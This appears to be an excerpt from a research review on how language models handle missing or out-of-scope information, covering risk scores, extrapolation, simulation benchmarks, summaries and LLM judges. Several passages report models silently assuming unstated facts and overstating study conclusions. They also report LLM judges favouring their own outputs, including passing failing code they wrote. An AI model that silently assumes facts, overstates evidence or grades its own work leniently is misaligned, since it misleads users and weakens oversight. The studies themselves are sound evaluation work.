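| Claude Opus 5 | 90% | 91% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 87% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 37% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77% | 81% | 54% | 19% |

The best model passed fewer than a third of the cases, mostly because it never carried out some of the tests and orders, and to a lesser extent because it left out one question. Claude Opus 5 completed the required steps in only 44% of cases, so it couldn't have passed more than that even if it had asked every question perfectly. The first column is an average over topics, which can hide how often a model misses at least one. A model that raises each of four topics 90% of the time, independently, raises all four in only 66% of cases.

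It can be fair to fail a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis but skips a step. The skipped step may make no difference in a single case, but over many patients, a doctor who doesn't ask about allergies will eventually prescribe the wrong drug. An examiner who scores only the diagnosis will not detect this habit.

Some models had trouble interviewing patients. DeepSeek V4 Pro diagnosed 64% of the patients correctly when it received the full intake record at once, but only 29% when it had to interview them. GPT-5.4 did 13 percentage points better in the interview, though some of that gain may have come from the access to tests and examinations that the interview also gave the models. Raising the limit on the number of steps helped only a little, and unevenly, so most of the failures don't come from running out of steps.

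### Asking only if the answer could change

A must-ask list treats each topic as necessary for that case, whatever the patient has already said. But when a medical decision follows an explicit rule, a program can work out whether a missing fact still matters. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested this on clinical risk scores, which add up points from a few findings.

One of them is the HEART score for people who come to an emergency department with chest pain. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, the heart tracing (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high. For any set of unknown findings, the program calculates

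lowest possible score = known points + the minimum for each unknown

highest possible score = known points + the maximum for each unknown

If both fall in the same category, nothing that is missing can change the category and the program asks nothing. Suppose only the troponin result is missing:

| Known points | Possible scores | Possible risk | Ask for troponin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | Low | No |
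| 2 | 2 to 4 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | Moderate | No |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | Moderate or high | Yes |
| 7 | 7 to 9 | High | No |

When several findings are missing, the program requests one at a time and recalculates. A patient with 1 known point and neither an ECG nor a troponin result could score anything from 1 to 5. If the troponin result adds 0 points, the range shrinks to 1 to 3 and the ECG can no longer change the category. If it adds 1 point, the range is 2 to 4 and the program must request the ECG too.

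A program that treated the missing troponin as normal would classify the patient with 2 known points as low risk without comment. Vera Zúñiga notes that MedCalc-Bench, a standard benchmark for medical calculations, makes this silent assumption by design.

The experiment used 1,200 invented emergency cases and six risk scores or similar rules. In half of the cases, by design, the notes didn't settle the category. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each note and marked every finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code did the arithmetic. A simulated clinician answered the questions. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 handled the whole task itself, deciding when to ask and when to stop:

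| Method | Correct category | Questions per case | Risk put too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything missing | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only if the category could change | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Treat missing findings as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on its own | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

The calculation halved the number of questions without reducing accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well without the calculation, although 9.5% of its questions couldn't have changed the result. When the clinician sometimes didn't know the answer or got it wrong, Claude lost its advantage and chose the correct category in 83.5% of cases, compared with 87.0% for the program.

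Treating missing findings as normal had the highest accuracy in that harder condition, at 88.0%. The study counts a withheld answer as incorrect, and a method that asks few questions rarely gets "I don't know" in reply, so it rarely withholds an answer. Despite its accuracy, it was the most dangerous of the four methods, because it put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the program.

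Vera Zúñiga also ran the program on 584 published case reports about real patients. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Treating missing findings as normal gave the correct category for 69% of the reports overall and for 22% of those with a HEART score. Doctors don't write case reports to fill in a risk score, so hospital records may well be more complete. Even so, these results make it hard to defend assuming that a finding is normal because it isn't mentioned.

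The method works only when there is a rule with a fixed list of inputs and clear thresholds, and the question about ibuprofen has no such rule. It also counts a missing fact as relevant only if it could change the category. For a patient with 4 known points, the troponin result can't move the total out of "moderate", but a doctor would still order the test because a very high result can point to a heart attack in progress. A clinician still has to decide which facts matter for the patient beyond those the calculation identifies.

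### A risk with no period attached

The same check works when the missing fact is the horizon. None of the tests above sets out to remove it, so this example is invented:

> My health check says I have a 6% risk of a heart attack or stroke. Should I be taking something for it?

Suppose that the guideline recommends a drug when the risk over ten years is 10% or more. Some calculators give the risk over ten years and others over five. If 6% is the ten-year figure, the person is below the threshold. If it covers five years and the risk stays the same in the next five, the ten-year risk is

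1 − (1 − 0.06)² = 11.6%

which is above it. The answer is different, so the horizon is material and the reply has to ask for it or cover both cases. Other figures don't need the question:

| Stated risk | Ten-year risk if the figure covers ten years | Ten-year risk if it covers five | Ask about the period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 5.9% | No |
| 6% | 6% | 11.6% | Yes |
| 12% | 12% | 22.6% | No |

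Risk normally rises with age, so the five-year figures in the third column are a little low. That could matter for someone close to the threshold but not for the people in this table.

The person can probably find the period their risk figure covers in the letter from the health check, so "Does it say over how many years?" is a better question than one about their cholesterol. A model can also leave the period out of its own reply. A low HEART score covers roughly the next six weeks, but a patient who hears only "you're at low risk" may think that applies to the next twenty years.

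A test writer could use all three figures. The message with 6% tests whether the model points out that the time period is missing, and adding "over ten years" makes that message complete. The messages with 3% and 12% also leave out the period, but a model that won't answer them without it is over-hedging.

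## What happens when a scientific question goes beyond its data or conditions?

Suppose an engineer asks a model how strong a new plastic is but doesn't give the temperature. Plastics weaken as they warm up, so the question has no single answer, and the model can ask for the temperature.

A question can include all the necessary details and still go beyond the available evidence. For example, an engineer might ask for a material's strength at 200 °C when the laboratory tested it only up to 80 °C, or someone might ask how a drug affects a 70-year-old when the trial enrolled only teenagers.

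The engineer might also ask whether an additive that nobody has tried will make the plastic stronger. Even a full description of the experiment may not be enough to predict the result. A model can still guess, but it should call the answer a guess and explain that only the experiment can settle the question.

### Measured from 20 to 80 degrees, asked about at 200

This invented question goes beyond the range of its data:

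> We measured the tensile strength of our new plastic every 10 degrees from 20 to 80 °C. It fell in a straight line from 46 to 34 MPa. How strong will it be at 200 °C?

Tensile strength is the pull a material can take before it breaks, here in megapascals (MPa). The line through the measurements is S = 50 − 0.2T, which leads to a silent extrapolation:

> At 200 °C, the tensile strength will be about 10 MPa.

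The arithmetic is right, but other formulas fit the same measurements. The curve S = 50.9e^(−0.00504T) stays within half a megapascal of the line over the whole tested range, so measurements accurate to about 1 MPa can't separate the two:

| Temperature | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 46.0 MPa | 46.0 MPa |
| 50 °C | 40.0 MPa | 39.6 MPa |
| 80 °C | 34.0 MPa | 34.0 MPa |
| 200 °C | 10.0 MPa | 18.6 MPa |

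Both figures for 200 °C could be far too high, because many common plastics soften or melt well below that.

Adding an error margin doesn't solve the problem. The standard error of a fitted line at temperature T is

SE(T) = s√(1/n + (T − T̄)² / Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

where *s* is the typical scatter around the line, *n* the number of measurements and T̄ their average temperature. With seven measurements and a scatter of 1 MPa, the standard error is 0.4 MPa at 50 °C and 2.9 MPa at 200 °C. The 95% interval at 200 °C runs from about 2.6 to 17.4 MPa, which excludes the curve's 18.6. The formula assumes that the straight line continues, and that is exactly what nobody has checked.

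An adequate disclosure could read:

> Your measurements stop at 80 °C, so you can't determine the strength at 200 °C from them. Extending the line gives about 10 MPa, but the plastic may soften or melt before it gets that hot and have almost no strength. I'd check its melting point and test a sample at 200 °C before relying on it.

As with the plastic seal, a scorer should check that the answer states the tested range, labels the extrapolation as one and names the test to run. In the complete version of the question, the engineer can ask about 60 °C, which is within the tested range. The answer is then 38 MPa, and a warning about the range would be over-hedging.

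Another version could add that the plastic melts at 165 °C. The question would still go beyond the measurements, but the model could answer without them because the plastic would be liquid at 200 °C.

### Agreeing on a simulation before running it

When the missing fact is a condition of the experiment, the user can often supply it. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for such facts before settling the details of a simulation or calculation. For example, fluid flow around a cylinder depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's momentum with its stickiness. A model that picks a number without asking can produce a convincing simulation of a different flow from the one the user wanted.

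The benchmark has 1,142 cases in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. Information is missing in 570 of them, and the request contradicts itself in the other 572. The researchers altered well-posed problems by hand, and experts who hadn't made the alteration reviewed it. A case can have up to ten things to resolve, whereas in QuestBench one more value is always enough. The model asks a simulated user, who has the complete version, one question at a time and writes a final specification after at most 11 turns.

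An LLM judge makes three yes-or-no checks on each case:

- *R*: the final specification resolves every gap or contradiction.
- *I*: it preserves the task the user intended.
- *G*: the model clarified every gap or contradiction with the user.

The final resolution rate is the share of cases with R = I = 1. The conversation-grounded rate also requires G = 1. The silent resolution rate is the difference between the two.

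One case shows why the rates need to be separate. The user wanted to model steady heat flow through a slab but gave an equation for heat flow that changes over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the slab's length and the temperature at each end, and the simulated user told it each time to make a reasonable assumption. The final specification dropped the time term and gave a slab one metre long, with ends at 100 and 25 °C. A human rater counted the contradiction as resolved, but the model had never mentioned it. A user who sent the same request but wanted the time-dependent version would have had no chance to correct the mistake.

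The conversation-grounded rates for the two strongest models, in percent, were:

| Field | GPT-5.2, missing facts | Gemini 2.5 Pro, missing facts | GPT-5.2, contradictions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 28.5 | 13.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Solid mechanics | 38.2 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 91.8 |
| Materials science | 66.2 | 52.3 | 47.1 | 61.5 |
| Differential equations | 72.1 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 86.3 |

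The paper's abstract gives 52.7% as the best result for missing facts in fluid mechanics, but the discussion gives the same figure as GPT-5.2's rate across all four fields. The table implies an overall rate closer to 46%.

Across the five models, the gap between the final and conversation-grounded rates averaged 8.2 percentage points for missing facts and 14.7 for contradictions. So in most failures on missing facts, the final specification was wrong or incomplete, rather than a lucky guess. In the most extreme result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 31.5% of the contradictions in differential equations and raised none of them with the user.

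Somasekharan and colleagues conclude that models handle contradictions much more easily than missing facts. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a model gets credit for a case only if it resolves everything in it. Judging from their counts, incomplete cases have nearly four missing facts on average, while contradictory cases have little more than one contradiction. The models did worst on numerical settings, such as the choice of solver, where they clarified and resolved only 6 to 19% of the individual gaps. Users may well expect the software to choose these settings, although they can change the result.

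The main results also depend on an instruction to look for missing information and contradictions. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plainer prompt that only told it to ask whatever it would naturally ask. With this prompt, the model did about as well or better on missing facts in three of the four fields, but worse on contradictions, by 18 points in fluid mechanics. Both prompts make asking questions part of the task, so neither result shows what the model would do if someone simply requested a simulation.

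There are no cases with complete information, which would show whether a model hedges when it doesn't need to. The closest available measure is the share of a model's questions that were about a planted problem. For GPT-5.2 in fluid mechanics, this share was about 75% when facts were missing but only 25% when the request contradicted itself. GPT-5.2 also used all its turns in nearly a fifth of cases.

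### When only the experiment can tell

A model can be told every condition of an experiment and still be unable to predict the outcome. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments come from papers published after March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data, and the models had no web search. Some questions are multiple-choice, and others require an explanation or a number.

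Fifteen models answered between 14 and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, given questions in their own specialities, answered about 20% correctly. Both models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

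The ratings test whether a person or model recognises a limit, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. If a laboratory skipped experiments only when a prediction had the top rating, the predictions it relied on would be wrong about one time in five if they came from the experts and four times in five if they came from a typical model, even though the model's overall accuracy is about the same.

The experts' advantage came from being selective. If they were right on 80% of the questions with the top rating and at least 5% of the rest, an overall accuracy of 20% means that they gave the top rating to at most a fifth of the questions:

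0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

The 80% is therefore based on a fairly small number of answers. The question format may also explain some of the pattern. Multiple-choice questions made up 40% of the test and had three or four options, so guessing on those alone would give an overall score of roughly 10 to 13% if each had one right answer. The experts' 5% is lower, which suggests that a smaller share of the questions they judged infeasible were multiple-choice.

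The models were right more often on questions that human experts had rated as feasible, but the models' own ratings didn't reflect which outcomes were easier for them to predict.

Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average and hardly changed the models' stated confidence. Background that the models wrote themselves usually made their predictions worse. A clarifying question would therefore help little with most of these items, and a good reply would name the experiment needed. Sehwag and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the results don't show whether later models judge feasibility better.

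### Summaries that lose the limits of a study

Sometimes a text states the limits of its conclusions and the model leaves them out. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened conclusions by dropping words that limit them to certain people or quantities, restating past-tense results in the present tense, or turning findings into recommendations.

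One abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment for that group. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, so a reader could assume the result also applied to long-term treatment.

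For the 100 medical abstracts, these were the shares with at least one broad conclusion:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across the models, telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the exception. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, cut the odds by 76%.

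Some of the differences the paper reports sound larger than they are because they are given in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries as 39 times more likely to contain broad conclusions. In the table above, such conclusions appear in 89% of its summaries and 20% of the abstracts, about four and a half times as often. The same caution applies to the finding that the models' odds were nearly five times as high as those of experts who wrote summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

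A summary that draws a broader conclusion than the original paper may still be right. Peters and Chin-Yee counted even a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as broader, and did not check whether the evidence justified it. A paper can also overstate its own results. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), Thelwall used a language model to rate the strength of papers' main claims. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section, so a summary that matches the abstract can still be too confident.

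No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared. *Generics in science communication* (2026) provides related evidence about "generics", which are sentences such as "the drug lowers blood pressure", without specifying for whom or how often. Models rated such claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did, and ChatGPT-5, unlike people, preferred them for reporting science.

The closest test of current models is from October 2026. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined long research reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence, with 3 or more counting as material. On the largest of the four question sets, the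 results were:

| System | Materially overstated conclusions | Severely overstated (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The problem persists, but these rates can't show whether it has grown or shrunk since 2025. That is because combining many papers is harder than summarising one, and a program that searches for objections will find some for almost any conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggested using Claude for scientific summaries because its models stayed closest to the originals, but here both Claude models overstated conclusions about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

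### How direct is the evidence?

These studies observe different things, and only one of them scores whether a model tells the user about a gap:

| Study | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Somasekharan and colleagues | Questions a user, then writes a specification | Whether it raised each gap and resolved it correctly |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Predicts a result and rates feasibility | Whether its rating tracks its accuracy |
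| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summarises a text | Whether it keeps the limits stated there |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Writes a report from many sources | Whether its conclusions fit the cited evidence |

Even the direct evidence covers only part of scope disclosure. Somasekharan and colleagues give credit for clarifying a gap in conversation, so a model that clearly listed its assumptions only in the final specification would probably get no credit for it. The feasibility ratings are even less direct evidence. A model could rate a question as infeasible when a form requires a rating, yet not mention this in an ordinary reply. It could also judge feasibility badly but add a warning to every prediction.

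The summaries test a necessary skill, because a model that omits "over 26 weeks" when the phrase is in the text it is summarizing is unlikely to mention that limit when answering from memory. But the summaries aren't written for a user with a particular need, so they don't show whether the omitted detail would have mattered.

A test writer could give a model the dulaglutide abstract and ask whether, on this evidence, the drug will keep a 15-year-old's blood sugar under control for five years. A good reply would point out that the trial lasted 26 weeks. If the question were about a 60-year-old, a good reply would point out that the trial enrolled only young people. The complete version, which the abstract can answer, would ask whether the drug did better than a placebo in young people over 26 weeks, and the right answer would be yes, without caveats.

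## Can an automated judge tell disclosure from overconfidence?

A program can check whether a model picked option C or gave seven weeks as the answer, but it can't easily check whether a free-text reply explains that a worker's notice period depends on length of service. A model can word this in many ways, and a search for words such as "depends" would also match vague replies like "it depends on many factors". It is slow for people to read thousands of replies, so most tests use an LLM judge.

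An automated judge can miss an unstated assumption because it makes the same one. If the judge and the model it is grading both assume a worker is American, the judge can rate "no notice is required" as complete and correct. For this reason, Wang and Suresh had people label the countries in their audit. A judge can also accept a vague caveat as disclosure, or favour replies from its own provider's models.

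### Four judges, one criterion

Afrasyab's experiment with shortened medical messages used a one-sentence criterion. A reply passed if it acknowledged that important information was missing, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. Any other reply counted as overconfident. Four judges from different companies graded the same 200 replies, 50 from each model, and approved these percentages:

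| Model that replied | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |

Any two judges agreed on 88% of replies on average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because every judge approved most replies. Two judges who each approved 78% at random, which is the average rate, would agree 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, is therefore

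(0.88 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.65

The choice of judge hardly changes Claude Opus 4.8's result, but it changes GPT-5.5's a lot. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies to be overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30% on average. GPT-5.5 ranks second of the four models when it is the only judge, but close to last by the other judges' figure.

### Leniency or favouritism?

GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of other companies' models, so favouritism can't explain the whole gap. It approved 83% of the other three models' replies, compared with 78% for the other judges. Subtracting this general leniency from the gap on its own replies leaves

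(86 − 70) − (83 − 78) = 11 percentage points

The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4 for Grok 4.3 and −2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Afrasyab also fitted a logistic regression to all 800 verdicts, with separate terms for the model that replied, the judge's leniency, and whether the model and judge shared a provider. For GPT-5.5 alone, a shared provider raised the log-odds of approval by 0.52, but the 95% interval (−0.10 to 1.35) includes zero, so the data are compatible with no favouritism. That isn't surprising, since 11 points is only five or six replies out of 50.

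Across all four providers, the estimate was 0.35, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.56. As a further check, Afrasyab paired the judges with the models in all 24 possible ways and recalculated the effect each time. The true pairing gave the largest effect, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the smallest this test can produce with four judges.

A much larger experiment found the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unnamed answers from best to worst. Without favouritism, the judges would give their own answers an average rank of 4.5, because some judges' weak answers would balance others' strong ones. The published results imply an average of about 3.4.

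The main measure compares verdicts on the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

The judges' bias toward their own answers averaged 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, so a judge doesn't appear biased just because its answer is good. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99% of its competitors, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges usually ranked that answer first too.

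Hiding the models' names doesn't remove the bias. The judges in the main experiment didn't see the names, and when Ansari and colleagues revealed them on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Judges may be responding to a familiar style. Doubling an answer's length also improved its rank by 1.3 places, so judges could reward a reply padded with caveats. The ranking criteria covered general quality, such as accuracy and completeness, and a planned review by physicians is unfinished. The experiment is therefore better evidence of favouritism than of which answers were best.

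Replacing a ranking with yes-or-no questions doesn't stop judges from favouring their own output either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether computer code would pass particular tests, a question whose answer a program can check. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the code. A strong model's errors may be harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of problems matched for difficulty.

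On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own replies nearly 5 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own 11 points higher than predicted, while the Llama models showed no clear preference for their own replies. On a test of instruction-following, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

### Judges compared with clinicians

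Favouritism affects how models rank, while general leniency makes them all look safer than they are. Detecting that leniency requires human graders. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies in Afrasyab's experiment without seeing the models' names or the judges' verdicts. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while the four automated judges approved between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected 17 of the 42 replies that GPT-5.5 approved. All four judges were significantly more lenient than that clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other one.

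The clinicians agreed with each other on 37 of the 50 replies, a kappa of 0.47. Afrasyab suggests that they may have been applying different but defensible policies. One clinician may expect a question before any advice, while another accepts conditional advice that keeps the patient safe, and the criterion doesn't specify which to require. In reply to the message about cocaine that stopped in the middle of a word, Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed out that the question was cut off, guessed the rest and gave a firm answer. GPT-5.5 marked the reply as a fail, although some clinicians might accept it.

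Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. In 28 of the 50 cases, the cut had removed a clinical fact that the answer needed. The judges approved 79% of these replies on average, while the stricter clinician approved 46% and the other approved 68%. Yet the judges agreed with one another most on prompts like these. Even when all four judges approved a reply, the stricter clinician rejected it about a quarter of the time.

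Using more judges didn't clearly help. When at least two of the four judges had to approve a reply, agreement with the stricter clinician was low, with a kappa of 0.30. Requiring all four to approve raised it to 0.56, but Grok 4.3 alone reached 0.55. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to establish which of these rules is best.

LLM judges can do better when the task is more precise. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine LLM judges graded short answers to medical flashcards that came with a reference answer. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as closely as physicians agreed with their colleagues (kappa of 0.694 versus 0.709). Deciding whether a short answer matches a reference leaves less room for interpretation than deciding whether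 uncertainty is "appropriate", so the criterion may explain part of the leniency in Afrasyab's experiment.

Four of the five models that both answered and judged still favoured their own answers. The physicians withheld a verdict more often as the questions became harder, but seven of the nine judges did so in at most about 0.5% of cases. A test writer therefore can't rely on a judge to pick out the replies that need a human check.

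### Why the data can't reveal a silent assumption

Many checks test whether the evidence supports a model's answer. Suppose a model gives only the return on a mutual fund's Direct plan. Neither the reply nor the fund's records change if the investor holds the Regular plan instead. A check that compares only the reply with the records must therefore produce the same result for both investors, although the reply is wrong for the one in the Regular plan.

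Yadav and colleagues tried checking whether every percentage quoted in an answer appeared in the data the model had received. This check passed 31 of 35 misleading answers about monthly investments.

They also had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers from the first of their three studies. In 44 of them, the model had put a false label on a figure, such as calling a change in assets "net inflow". Another 52 were silent readings, which correctly answered one possible meaning of a vague question without mentioning the others. There were also 61 acceptable answers, and five with confused dates. The judge received different information in each run:

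| Told what the user meant? | Also shown | False labels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Data and definitions | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Data and definitions | 40 | 42 | 17 |

When the judge was given the user's intended meaning, adding the data without field definitions raised the number of wrong answers it passed from 18 to 43. It may have accepted more of them because the quoted figure appeared in the data. Adding a definition of each field, such as "change in total assets, including market movements", reduced the number to zero.

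A judge outside a test doesn't know what the user meant. When the judge wasn't told this, the definitions still helped it identify 40 of the 44 false labels, and it marked all 44 answers as wrong. But it passed 42 of the 52 silent readings, partly because its instructions asked whether the reply answered the question as asked, and a silent reading of a vague question does. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to answer such questions itself, it mostly pointed out the gap or asked about it, so it could often recognise the problem but usually didn't penalise it in other models' answers.

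Yadav and colleagues suggest requiring the reply to state its interpretation, or giving the judge a reference answer for each reading, but they tested neither. A judge given only the definitions would also be a poor filter for a live service, because it rejected 17 of the 61 acceptable answers.

### Telling the grader about the user

A test writer can supply what the judge lacks. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, added a set of follow-up questions and answers to each vague request. For "Is coffee good for you?", the grader might learn that the user has high blood pressure. Graders then compared pairs of replies from models that hadn't seen this information. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won, with ties making up the rest:

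| Models compared | LLM judges, no context | LLM judges, with context | People, no context | People, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

Giving LLM judges context changed which model they preferred in all three comparisons, although one had been almost a tie without it. No model judged a comparison it was part of. Agreement among the LLM judges rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among people rose by only 3 to 5 points, and they preferred the same model with or without context in every comparison. Malaviya and colleagues think LLM judges may check each stated requirement more systematically than people do. Graders with context also cited style or length less often as reasons for their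 choices.

The models are old, and language models wrote the follow-up questions. Human reviewers considered about three-quarters of those questions important. The results are still a good reason to distrust a judge's verdict on a vague question when the judge knows nothing about the user. But giving the judge a single context isn't enough to score disclosure. If the judge knows only that the worker has seven years' service, a reply that assumes seven years without saying so looks perfect. Grading the same reply again for a worker with three years' service would expose the assumption.

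### A grading protocol

For the redundancy question without the length of service, a grading protocol based on these results would have four parts:

1. Give the judge a list of the missing elements and a separate question about each. Here it would ask whether the reply requests the length of service, states the length it assumes, or gives the notice for different lengths. "Consult a lawyer" fails all three.
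2. Supply a reference answer for each plausible value, such as three weeks for three years and seven for seven. The judge records what the reply tells each worker, and a program compares this with the reference. Define any term that a judge could misread, such as "full years of service".
3. Use judges from providers whose models are not in the test, and the same judges for every model. Excluding only each model's own provider, as Afrasyab did in one analysis, leaves each model with a different set of judges, and some sets are stricter than others.
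4. Have at least two experts grade a random sample without seeing the models' names or the judges' verdicts. They should agree beforehand on whether conditional advice is acceptable. The sample should contain complete versions as well as incomplete ones, because a judge that credits every question and caveat would otherwise seem accurate.

The evidence for these parts is uneven:

| Part | Tested so far | Not yet tested |
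|---|---|---|
| Named missing elements | *Thomson* scores replies against such a list | Whether a list makes judges less lenient than a general criterion |
| Reference for each reading | Definitions help a judge find false labels, and one intended reading helps it find silent ones | A full set of references, one for each reading |
| Judges from other providers | Mixed panels reduce favouritism but don't remove it | Whether they judge disclosure as clinicians or lawyers would |
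| Human checks | Clinicians graded 50 replies to shortened messages | The same comparison on matched complete versions |

No experiment above tested all four parts together.

The human sample can also correct a judge's overall approval rate. Let *S* be the share of acceptable replies that the judge approves and *F* the share of unacceptable replies that it approves. The corrected rate is

(judge's approval rate − F) / (S − F)

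GPT-5.5 approved 25 of the 26 replies that the stricter clinician judged acceptable and 17 of the 24 that the clinician judged unacceptable, so *S* is 96% and *F* is 71%. The correction divides by the difference between them, which is only 25 points, so each percentage point of error in the judge's approval rate becomes four points in the corrected rate. With a judge this lenient, rewriting the criterion is likely to help more than correcting the scores.

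## Why do models answer anyway, and what reduces it?

A model that tells a worker "seven weeks' notice" without being given the length of service either failed to detect that a fact was missing or detected it and answered anyway. Fixing the first failure requires giving the model something to check the question against, while fixing the second requires making it better at withholding an answer.

### Noticing the gap and answering regardless

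Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, so researchers can look there for signs that a model noticed the gap. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, had an LLM judge read the steps of two open models. The questions were maths problems with a premise removed and incomplete questions in fields such as history and medical diagnosis. Their results imply this breakdown:

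| Model | Didn't mention the gap | Mentioned it but answered | Withheld an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |

Both failures are common. Gu and colleagues concentrate on the middle column, where the models wrote that something was missing and then gave a definite answer. But the first column, where the models didn't mention that anything was missing, accounts for 60 to 67% of the failures. Training a model to act on the gaps it mentions can't help in those cases.

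The split is approximate, because written reasoning isn't a full record of what determines a reply and can leave out an assumption the model relies on. A reply that stated its assumption and then answered would probably count as a failure here, even though it would be scope disclosure.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that when models mentioned missing information, they tended to do so within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They then kept going, and their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Some models filled the gap with an estimate, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and used it in the calculation.

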